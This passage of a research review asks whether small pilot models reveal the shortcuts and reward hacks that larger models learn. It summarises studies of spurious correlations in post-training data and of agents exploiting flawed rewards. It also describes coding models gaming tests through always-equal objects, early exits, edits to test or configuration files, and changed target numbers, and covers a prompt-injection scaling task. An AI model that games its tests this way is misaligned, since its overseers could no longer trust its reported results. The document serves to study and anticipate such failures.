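### Accidental correlations in real training data

In all these contests, researchers created the correlation on purpose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for correlations that developers had introduced by accident. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant, using data that developers assemble from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If the coding dataset contains unusually formal questions, a model may learn to answer formal questions with code.

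In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. In 20 attempts with each wording, the model denied that 2+5=7 every time it was asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when it was asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It evidently encoded the right answer, but the form of the question triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to find such faults. The user describes a fault, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF then combines up to five attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes prompts that have them. A second language model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how clearly they show the fault. SURF is more likely to pick attributes from high-scoring prompts in the next round, so after several rounds the search concentrates on the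 kinds of prompt that trigger the fault.

A second tool, TURF, traces a fault back to the training data. It requires a model whose training data are public, so the test used Tülu 3, a set of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. TURF searches descriptions of the training answers for the 1,000 closest matches to the faulty behaviour, then counts which attributes are most common in the corresponding questions. When Tülu 3 answered a formally worded question with unnecessary code, 831 of the 1,000 corresponding questions had formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

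A match like this could be a coincidence, so Murray and colleagues also changed the data and retrained. In about 250 training examples, the user asks when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer rejects the claim. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims of this form too, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models retrained without the 250 examples, or with added examples of true claims and correct answers, rejected fewer true claims.

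The whole training set has about 940,000 examples, so fewer than one in 3,700 taught this shortcut. A pretrained model can already recognise a question about an inventor, and fine-tuning only has to connect that form of question to a response. Rare shortcuts of this kind are probably much easier for a small model to learn than rare tasks that require new features, so this result need not conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that small models miss rare tasks.

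### Tülu 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

Tülu 3 comes in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, all three learned to imitate the same example answers, and the rest of their post-training was similar. This makes them an unusually good test of the effect of size, since few developers release models this large with their training data.

Murray and colleagues measured each shortcut by adding its cue to ordinary prompts and recording how much more often the behaviour appeared. They compared the three sizes on three shortcuts:

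- giving very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- leaving out any introductory sentence before the code when the prompt contains "Write a Python function"
- using a particular format for the solution when a mathematics problem comes with a story about its characters

All three models had learned all three shortcuts to a substantial degree. The 8-billion-parameter model followed them most consistently, but the researchers saw no other clear pattern related to model size. A pilot with the smallest model would have found three shortcuts that were also present in a model 50 times larger, though it might have somewhat overstated their strength.

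This is encouraging for pilots, but it covers only three shortcuts, and the way the researchers chose them probably favours the result. They used the 8-billion-parameter model as their testbed, so they presumably found the shortcuts there before measuring them in the larger models. Shortcuts chosen because they are strong in one model will tend to look weaker in others, even if size has no effect. Starting from the small model also can't reveal shortcuts that only the largest model learned, which are the ones a pilot would miss. A better check would be to run SURF separately on the 405-billion-parameter model and then test the small model for whatever it found.

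One weakness of the measure is that a model might give shorter answers in Malay even without the examples that taught it to, because translating a question changes more than one cue. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a Tülu 3 dataset that calls for brief answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. To check whether the rewriting alone could explain this, they also tested Qwen2-7B, an unrelated model that had not trained on that dataset, and its results changed little. The comparison of sizes would be more convincing with a similar control.

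Commercial models give a more mixed picture. For each fault, Murray and colleagues ran SURF on several of them and counted how many of the 75 best prompts it found really triggered the fault. These are the results for three Claude models:

| Fault | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Contradicting the user wrongly | 52% | 39% | 9% |
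| Answering with unnecessary code | 28% | 15% | 32% |
| Focusing on the task and ignoring the user's distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% |

Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, but Haiku is its smallest line and Opus was the largest of the three. Anyone using Haiku as a pilot for Opus would have greatly overestimated Opus's problems with refusing and contradicting, and underestimated its tendency to ignore distress. Differences in training data could explain much of the gap between the models. The percentages also depend on how well each search went, and they do not measure how often users would encounter a fault. Still, the smaller model's faults were clearly not all weaker in the larger one.

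### Shortcuts through later stages of training

A team could also save money by ending its pilot after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3's developers released each model at three points: after supervised fine-tuning, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. Murray and colleagues followed three shortcuts through these stages in the 8-billion-parameter model. None disappeared, but some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple rule that would have predicted which.

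Even a shortcut that led to wrong answers survived the final stage of training, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up sympy's output, often wrongly. When the researchers added LaTeX to problems from another collection, the finished model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

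A pilot that ends after supervised fine-tuning can therefore reveal shortcuts that will remain at the end of training, but it predicts their final strength poorly and cannot reveal shortcuts that later stages introduce.

### Surnames and birthplaces

The smallest Tülu 3 model had 8 billion parameters. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared much smaller models, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and controlled how reliable the shortcut was. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise they chose the attribute at random. The surname is the shortcut, and the core feature is what the training text states about that person.

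The models first read 50 differently worded descriptions of each of 10,000 people. They then learned to answer questions about half of these people and to reply "I don't know" to questions about people who weren't in the descriptions. Wang and colleagues tested them on the other half of the known people and on 5,000 more unknown people, whose names followed the same distribution.

As ρ increased, the models recalled fewer facts about people they had read about and less often said "I don't know" when asked about someone unfamiliar. Making the models ten times larger did not relieve either problem. This is probably because a model that relies on surnames has trouble telling a known Ivanov from an unknown one. Training it to say "I don't know" about the unknown Ivanov then also makes it less likely to answer questions about the known one.

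This result suggests that more capacity to memorise would not solve the problem. A strong surname pattern still interfered in larger models, even though they have more room to store facts about individuals and each person appeared in 50 descriptions. But all these models are small by current standards and learned from simple, artificial text, so we can't assume the same is true between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters.

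Wang and colleagues found related errors in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They asked factual questions and measured how closely the things named in the question and in the model's answer are associated, based on how often they occur in the same Wikipedia articles. The closer the association, the more confident the models were and the more often they repeated the same answer over ten attempts. In two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, methods for detecting false answers worked barely better than chance when the association was closest. The models tested differ in far more than size, so the results show only that such associations still cause problems in large models.

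A theoretical result in the same paper, about a type of regression that approximates very wide neural networks, suggests why size may matter little here. Some inputs lie in regions where the label is almost always the same, and others in a region where the label is random. Wang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a model can fit every training example, including the random ones, and still give confident answers for new inputs in the regions with a strong pattern. Only a model that memorises each example and learns no general pattern would avoid this, and it would be useless for new inputs. A surname that usually indicates the birthplace helps to predict it for most people, so training pushes small and large models alike to learn the association.

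## When do larger models find shortcuts that smaller ones miss?

Murray and colleagues compared shortcuts they had probably found in the smallest Tülu 3 model. Studies that look for failures at every model size have found some that appear only in larger models. The clearest examples come from agents trained with a flawed reward.

CoinRun rewards exactly what its designers want. In the cases below, the reward instead measures something that usually goes with good performance, and an agent can sometimes raise it by doing the task badly. Researchers call this reward hacking. A team with a pilot run has the same problem with either kind of reward.

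### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments. They trained agents on each flawed reward, then measured how well the agents did on the intended reward. They also varied the width and depth of the networks, so that the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

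| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Larger agents did worse | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
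| Pandemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (video game) | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The pandemic agent decided each day whether to tighten, relax or keep social-distancing rules. When its reward did not account for political consequences, larger agents tightened the rules sooner, before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might face unrest if it imposed strict rules without a visible reason.

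In the glucose simulation the change was gradual. Larger agents reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger agents' treatment cost more overall.

Riverraid is a counterexample, because larger agents did no worse than smaller ones under either of its two flawed rewards. The first rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the intended reward was the game score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and scored more points, so the flaw did no harm. Under the second, longer training was harmful, as the flawed and intended rewards both rose at first, and then the intended one fell. A short pilot could have missed that decline even with a full-size network.

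### A car that stops on the ramp

In one traffic simulation, cars from a ramp merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls the acceleration of a merging car and observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The other cars imitate human drivers by going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The designers want short commutes, but the flawed reward is the average speed of all cars.

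Smaller agents merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their car on the ramp and never merged. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down, and average speed went up because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp. The average commute time also went up, because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

Stopping one car can raise the average speed, as an invented example shows. If 20 cars all drive at 27 metres per second, their average speed is 27. If one stops and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5.

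The agents began stopping on the ramp at a certain size, rather than doing so gradually more often as they grew. A team that had run its pilot below that size would have seen agents that merged properly, so it would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a small, trusted agent could help detect a large one that misbehaves. Their detectors measured how differently the two agents acted in the same situations. For the average-speed reward, the trusted agent had a single layer of four neurons. Three detectors ranked a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

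Anyone who could compute the intended reward would have had a better clue, because in this case the flawed and intended rewards were negatively correlated across runs of the same agent. This was not true of the other cases that Pan and colleagues examined. But a positive correlation doesn't guarantee safety, since agents also exploited rewards that correlated well with the intended one.

A network with only four neurons can stop a car by outputting "brake" in every situation. The small agents therefore probably missed this strategy because training never led them to it, though Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

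### Coding models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

The networks in these simulations were tiny by today's standards, but *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that learn to program. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, and the tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early, or tamper with a configuration file of the testing tool. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete set used only for evaluation.

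In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes trained with the same reward and training budget. By the end, 8% of the programs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model were hacks, compared with 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three different developers ended up between 45% and 50%, so the result is not specific to Qwen. A pilot with the smallest model would have suggested that the loopholes hardly mattered. Because the training budgets were equal, the experiment doesn't show whether the smallest model would also have learned to hack with more training.

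A short run of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, would also have been misleading. A pilot that stopped at step 100 would have shown the model getting better at programming, because the share of complete tests it passed rose to 49% around then. That share then fell to 12%, and the hack rate did not stay above 25% until about step 164.

Beigi and colleagues found a sign that appeared before sustained hacking. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well passed 35% at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Some versions of the model did well on the questions while hacking less than 5% of the time, and 20 steps later their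 hack rate averaged 37%.

These questions would help a team whose pilot is short but full-sized. They would help much less with a small pilot, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered well on only 10% of the programs even at the end of training. The researchers also picked the 35% threshold after seeing the results, so another team could not simply adopt it.

Closing one loophole may also expose another. Beigi and colleagues copied the 14-billion-parameter model at about step 180, closed two of the three loopholes and continued training. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of all programs exploited the remaining loophole, depending on which one was still open.

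### Size is not the only thing that matters

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a less orderly pattern. Its models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and could edit both the problem file and the test file. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Several models of equal or larger size improved at the real task instead.

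The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had produced when it couldn't find a correct answer. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters stayed below 20%. Size doesn't seem to be the only factor, because Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hardly cheated at all.

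One of the resistant small models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, could still learn to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 solutions, 5% of which were cheats, and it eventually cheated about 80% of the time. That dataset contained only 100 cheats, against roughly 190 in the larger dataset, so the share of cheats seems to have mattered more than the number. This resembles the theorem on rare features, in which a small network learns a rare task once the task becomes common enough.

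The way reinforcement learning works may explain why size sometimes matters so abruptly. It can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally. If a model tries an exploit with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it finds the exploit within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a training run allows 100,000 attempts. A large model that tries the exploit once in 1,000 attempts is almost certain to find it, while a small model that tries it once in a million has about a 10% chance. Once a model has found an exploit that earns high reward, training quickly makes it common. Two models that both rarely try an exploit at first could therefore end up far apart, with one almost never hacking and the other hacking constantly. Examples of cheating in the fine-tuning data would make a model try the exploit more often, which fits Khalifa and colleagues' results.

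If this is right, small models should reveal flaws that ordinary behaviour already triggers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a case. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions, and a weak verifier awarded credit for each criterion it classified as met. At the first measurement, about 39% of the newly awarded credits were already mistaken, so no model had to discover unusual behaviour to trigger the flaw. The share then rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, so a pilot on the smallest model would have revealed the increase seen in the larger two.

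Other studies found that larger models exploit a flawed reward no more than small ones, or even less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same imperfect reward model, which predicts how good an answer is. The gap between its predictions and the scores from a better reference model was almost the same for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, so a small pilot would have revealed that shortcut but overstated its effect on larger models.

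*SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for more capable models, but never zero. This gap can overstate how much weak models rely on shortcuts, because an agent that attempts a real solution may still fail a hidden test for lack of skill.

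A small pilot can also be a poor guide to choosing a training method. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that process images and text with an easily exploitable reward, and found that the ranking of training algorithms by resistance to hacking changed with model size. The most resistant algorithm at 2 billion parameters might not be the most resistant at 8 billion.

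### Cues planted in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a shortcut from examples in its prompt, without training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and then a new text to label. When an example had one particular label, they ended its text with a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label, which a model that relies on the trigger gets wrong.

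They tested two versions of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, and concluded that larger models use such shortcuts more. Averaging their results for OPT over four datasets gives weaker support for this:

| Model | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with trigger word | Drop with trigger sentence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
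| OPT, 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT, 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Only the largest model stands out with the trigger word, while the sentence lowers accuracy by nearly the same amount at every size. The largest model also started from a higher accuracy, so its accuracy could fall further. With the sentence, it still labelled about 57% of the texts correctly, slightly more than the smallest model's 54.5%.

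Tang and colleagues report the same trend for a second type of task, in which the model extracts a name or a date from a sentence, but most of their figures show the opposite. When a word marked the wrong answer, performance on film questions dropped by 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model and 6.6 for the largest. On flight questions, the drops were 7.5 and 2.9 points.

In the GPT-2 results, by contrast, the smaller version labelled film reviews at chance level without the trigger word, and adding the word made almost no difference. The larger version was right 63% of the time without the trigger word and only 12% with it. A pilot with the smaller version would have missed this effect, but its chance-level accuracy would have clearly shown that it was too weak for the test. The smaller version could still follow a cue that was obvious enough, since the trigger sentence lowered its accuracy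 on product reviews by 42.5 points.

### Trends that reverse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks out of 99 submissions. Several involve misleading cues, but the winners can't be used to estimate how common this pattern is, because the contest selected for it.

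The task closest to a cue-conflict test is Hindsight Neglect. The prompt describes ten bets and states whether taking each one was the right decision. The right answer depends on the expected value, but in all ten examples the bettor also won when the expected value was positive and lost when it was negative. In the final question, the outcome and the expected value conflict. Someone takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The expected value is −$46.70, so the decision was wrong, but a model that judges by the outcome will answer that it was right.

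Small models answered about half of these questions correctly, as they would by guessing. Accuracy fell below chance from around 10²² training operations, because larger models had picked up the link between outcome and answer. McKenzie and colleagues explain several of the other tasks similarly: each contains an easy task that resembles the real one, and small models can do neither, while larger models do the easy one instead. For example, when asked what a beagle is not, larger models tended to answer "dog".

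Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell and then rose again. Four tasks continued to get worse with size, and one improved throughout. These are the results for five of them:

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
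|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Questions with "not" added | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Rounding to significant figures | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Using a redefined symbol | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Algebra after repetitive examples | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

On Hindsight Neglect, a pilot experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model would have missed the shortcut, while one with the 8-billion-parameter model would have found it. The largest model mostly did not use the shortcut, although comparing the two smaller models would have suggested that the problem gets worse with size. The 1-billion-parameter model was also trained on less text than the others (40 billion tokens against 780 billion), so the amount of training may explain part of the difference between it and the 8-billion-parameter model.

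Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do only the easy, misleading task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one, but they did not test this directly. The recovery was also incomplete, since even the largest model did worse than guessing on the questions with "not".

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, models have to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations because they learned to copy the sentences, then got worse because they began to follow the embedded instructions. A team that extrapolated from models below this point would have expected further improvement.

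These exact tasks are no longer a good measure of the best models. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 reached 100% in 2023. The pattern may still apply to harder tasks, which may contain subtler misleading cues that only today's largest models can use.

### Longer reasoning with the same model

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning can change which features they use. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning without changing the models' size or training. They asked models to predict 500 students' grades from facts about the students' lives, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades.

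Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 based its predictions mainly on study time. As it reasoned for longer, it used study time less and sleep and stress more, and its predictions became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse when told to reason for longer. Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend, and Qwen3-32B improved. When models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse with longer reasoning.

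The models saw no students with known grades, so this shortcut came from what they already believed about students, not from the task. Longer reasoning gave more influence to less useful beliefs. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their grades, most models kept relying on study time at every reasoning length.

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly reduced accuracy on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, so longer reasoning does not necessarily hurt on tasks where larger models do worse. A pilot model that answers immediately may therefore behave differently from a full-scale model that reasons at length, even if training taught both the same features. Testing both models at several reasoning lengths would separate the effect of reasoning length from that of model size.

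### Which of these shortcuts could a pilot reveal?

**The small model cannot detect the cue.** This is the most likely explanation for Hindsight Neglect, where small models guessed. A pilot can't reveal such a shortcut directly, but a pilot model that misses the cue usually fails at the intended task too. If the model is at chance on examples where the shortcut and the core feature agree, the team can learn little from a cue-conflict test. It then needs a larger pilot or a more obvious version of the cue, such as Tang and colleagues' trigger sentence in place of a single word.

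A faint cue, such as a watermark in a photograph, is more dangerous when the pilot model can do the intended task without it, because the pilot model then looks both competent and free of the shortcut.

**A small model may miss a shortcut because it cannot carry out the strategy or because it never finds it.** The pandemic agents that tightened rules before an outbreak was visible may have needed a larger network to anticipate infections. The small traffic agents and Llama 3.2 more likely failed to find a strategy that they could have carried out. Watching a pilot run does not reveal either problem, but a team can test the reward without waiting for an agent to exploit it. The team could write a short script that stops the car on the ramp, or submit a program whose output registers as equal to every answer. If the strategy raises the flawed reward and lowers the intended one, that is a warning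 at any model size.

To find out whether training would amplify an exploit, the team could fine-tune a small model on examples of it and then continue with reinforcement learning, as Khalifa and colleagues did. Both methods only test exploits that someone has already thought of. A strong existing model could suggest more, and would probably find some that the pilot model could not.

**The small model has no pressure to find the shortcut.** Pressure can make a large difference even between models of the same size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant of the same size with additional reinforcement learning. Both rates come from one model family on one benchmark. That benchmark, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), also found that exploits became more common as tasks got longer. They rose sharply at the fifth step, the first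 one graded by criteria the agent could not check.

The difficulty of a task also affects how often models cheat, because a model that can win honestly gains little by cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat. Most of them cheated steadily more as the games got harder.

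Pilots can reveal this kind of shortcut if they train with the same reward for long enough and on tasks that are hard for them. Small models may even be under more pressure to cheat than large ones. In *Countdown-Code*, the 3-billion-parameter model that learned on its own to cheat did so by changing the target number to match an expression it could compute. If the full-scale model will work on long tasks with hidden checks, short exercises that the pilot can solve honestly are a poor substitute.

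Training on a correct reward can also suppress an exploit without erasing what the model learned about it. When Beigi and colleagues switched their 14-billion-parameter model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A pilot that ends with clean data could therefore look safe, while a full-scale run that later uses a flawed reward would quickly start to exploit it.

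## Do networks of different sizes build the same internal features?

A team can also compare the internal features of a pilot and a larger model. If networks of every size built the same features, a small network would contain the features that a large one could use, including the shortcuts. Universality is the idea that networks trained separately on similar data develop matching features. The linear-probe results for language models were one sign of it, since the ranking of text features barely changed between models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

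### From matching neurons to a shared model of the world

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several image networks and tried to match their neurons one to one, one to several, and group to group.

Comparing groups of neurons matters because two networks can hold the same information in different forms. Suppose one network has a neuron for fur and another for grass, and the two features are independent and equally variable. A second network has one neuron for fur plus grass and one for fur minus grass. Each of these has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the first network's fur neuron, but half their sum matches it exactly.

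*Agent Embeddings* (2018), a study of small game-playing networks, summarizes the main finding on image networks, which is that edge detectors in the early layers recur reliably, while features closer to the meaning of an image sometimes differ.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that networks' representations (the lists of numbers that describe an input at some layer) are converging on one statistical model of the world, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak models' representations varied more.

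Networks of different sizes may learn similar representations for three reasons. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best representation. Simplicity bias, which may be stronger in larger networks, then narrows the choice among representations that fit the data.

The hypothesis predicts that large models resemble each other, not that small models resemble large ones, so it supports pilot experiments on small models less than it seems to. By the capacity argument, two small networks may both fail to reach the best representation and settle on different ones.

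Convergence would not remove shortcuts either. In an idealised world, Huh and colleagues proved that networks which learn to recognise what occurs together end up with

similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant.

Suppose that 1% of scenes contain a cow, 20% contain grass and 0.9% contain both. The logarithm is then log 4.5, or about 1.5, compared with 0 for unrelated things. Every network that converged on this representation would encode the link between cows and grass, because the link is in the data's statistics. Huh and colleagues also accept that shortcuts may work well for a narrow purpose, and they limit their argument to systems that do many tasks, whereas a CoinRun agent has a very narrow purpose.

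### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. One gives both models the same inputs, finds the k inputs closest to each one in each model's representation, and counts how many of these neighbours the models have in common:

overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k).

Suppose k = 2 and there are five photographs, which the small model arranges mainly by background and the large one by animal.

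| Photograph | Nearest two, small model | Nearest two, large model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cow on grass | horse, cow on beach | horse, cow on beach | 2 |
| Horse on grass | cow on grass, cow on beach | cow on grass, cow on beach | 2 |
| Cow on beach | crab, lobster | cow on grass, horse | 0 |
| Crab on beach | lobster, cow on beach | lobster, cow on beach | 2 |
| Lobster on beach | crab, cow on beach | crab, cow on beach | 2 |

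The models share eight of ten neighbours, an overlap of 0.8. Only the image of the cow on the beach shows that one model uses the background and the other uses the animal. Like high average accuracy, a high overlap can hide a difference in shortcut use when few inputs separate the shortcut from the core feature. It would be better to calculate the overlap on those inputs alone.

The score also has to be compared with chance. Two unrelated models share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, where n is the number of inputs. That is 0.5 for these five photographs but only about 0.01 for the test by Huh and colleagues, which used 1,024 captioned images and k = 10. The highest score they found between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, which is far above chance but far below 1. They leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

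### Similarity scores that grow with the model

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, so it depends on distances and not only on which inputs are neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. The score expected by chance grows with the width of the representation relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more opportunities to score high by chance.

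To correct for this, they shuffled which caption belonged to which image, recalculated the best match many times, and set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. Then

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. Suppose two small models score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

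Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them.

Neighbour overlap has its own weakness, because the score depends on how many images are compared, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. In a large one, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption that names the same make. With k = 10 neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 images to 0.008 on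 15 million. It stayed stable only when k grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

They found that the overlap held up as the collection grew when both models processed images or both processed text. A pilot and a full-scale model normally train on the same kind of data, so this result matters more for pilots, and the sharp fall in overlap between image and text models has little bearing on them.

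Researchers still disagree about the overall arrangement of inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with model capacity after calibration, but the rise flattened when shared links also had to have similar lengths. The paper concluded that convergence in relationships extends beyond local neighbourhoods, whereas convergence in distances is much weaker.

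Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the simpler measure. They also question the calibration, because it turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85) for the LLaMA-1 language models. When they compared fixed layers instead of picking the best match, the trend with size kept its direction. The loss of the CKA trend may therefore come partly from the calibration.

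As models get stronger, they increasingly place the same inputs close together, at least at a coarse scale. This finding holds up best against these critiques. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a feature is active whenever a photograph shows a cow on grass, it could stand for the cow, the grass or either one. Even if two networks had features that were active on exactly the same training photographs, they could respond differently to a cow on a beach. The paper recommends studying representations through the tasks they serve, which is roughly what a cue-conflict test does for shortcuts.

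### Wide and deep image networks

These debates mostly concern models that differ in much more than size. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) made a cleaner comparison by training one type of image network, ResNet, at depths from 14 to 164 layers and at up to ten times the standard width. They compared the layers with CKA. Their version of CKA corrects for the number of inputs, and they did not rely on the best match between layers, so the criticism by Gröger and colleagues probably affects their results less.

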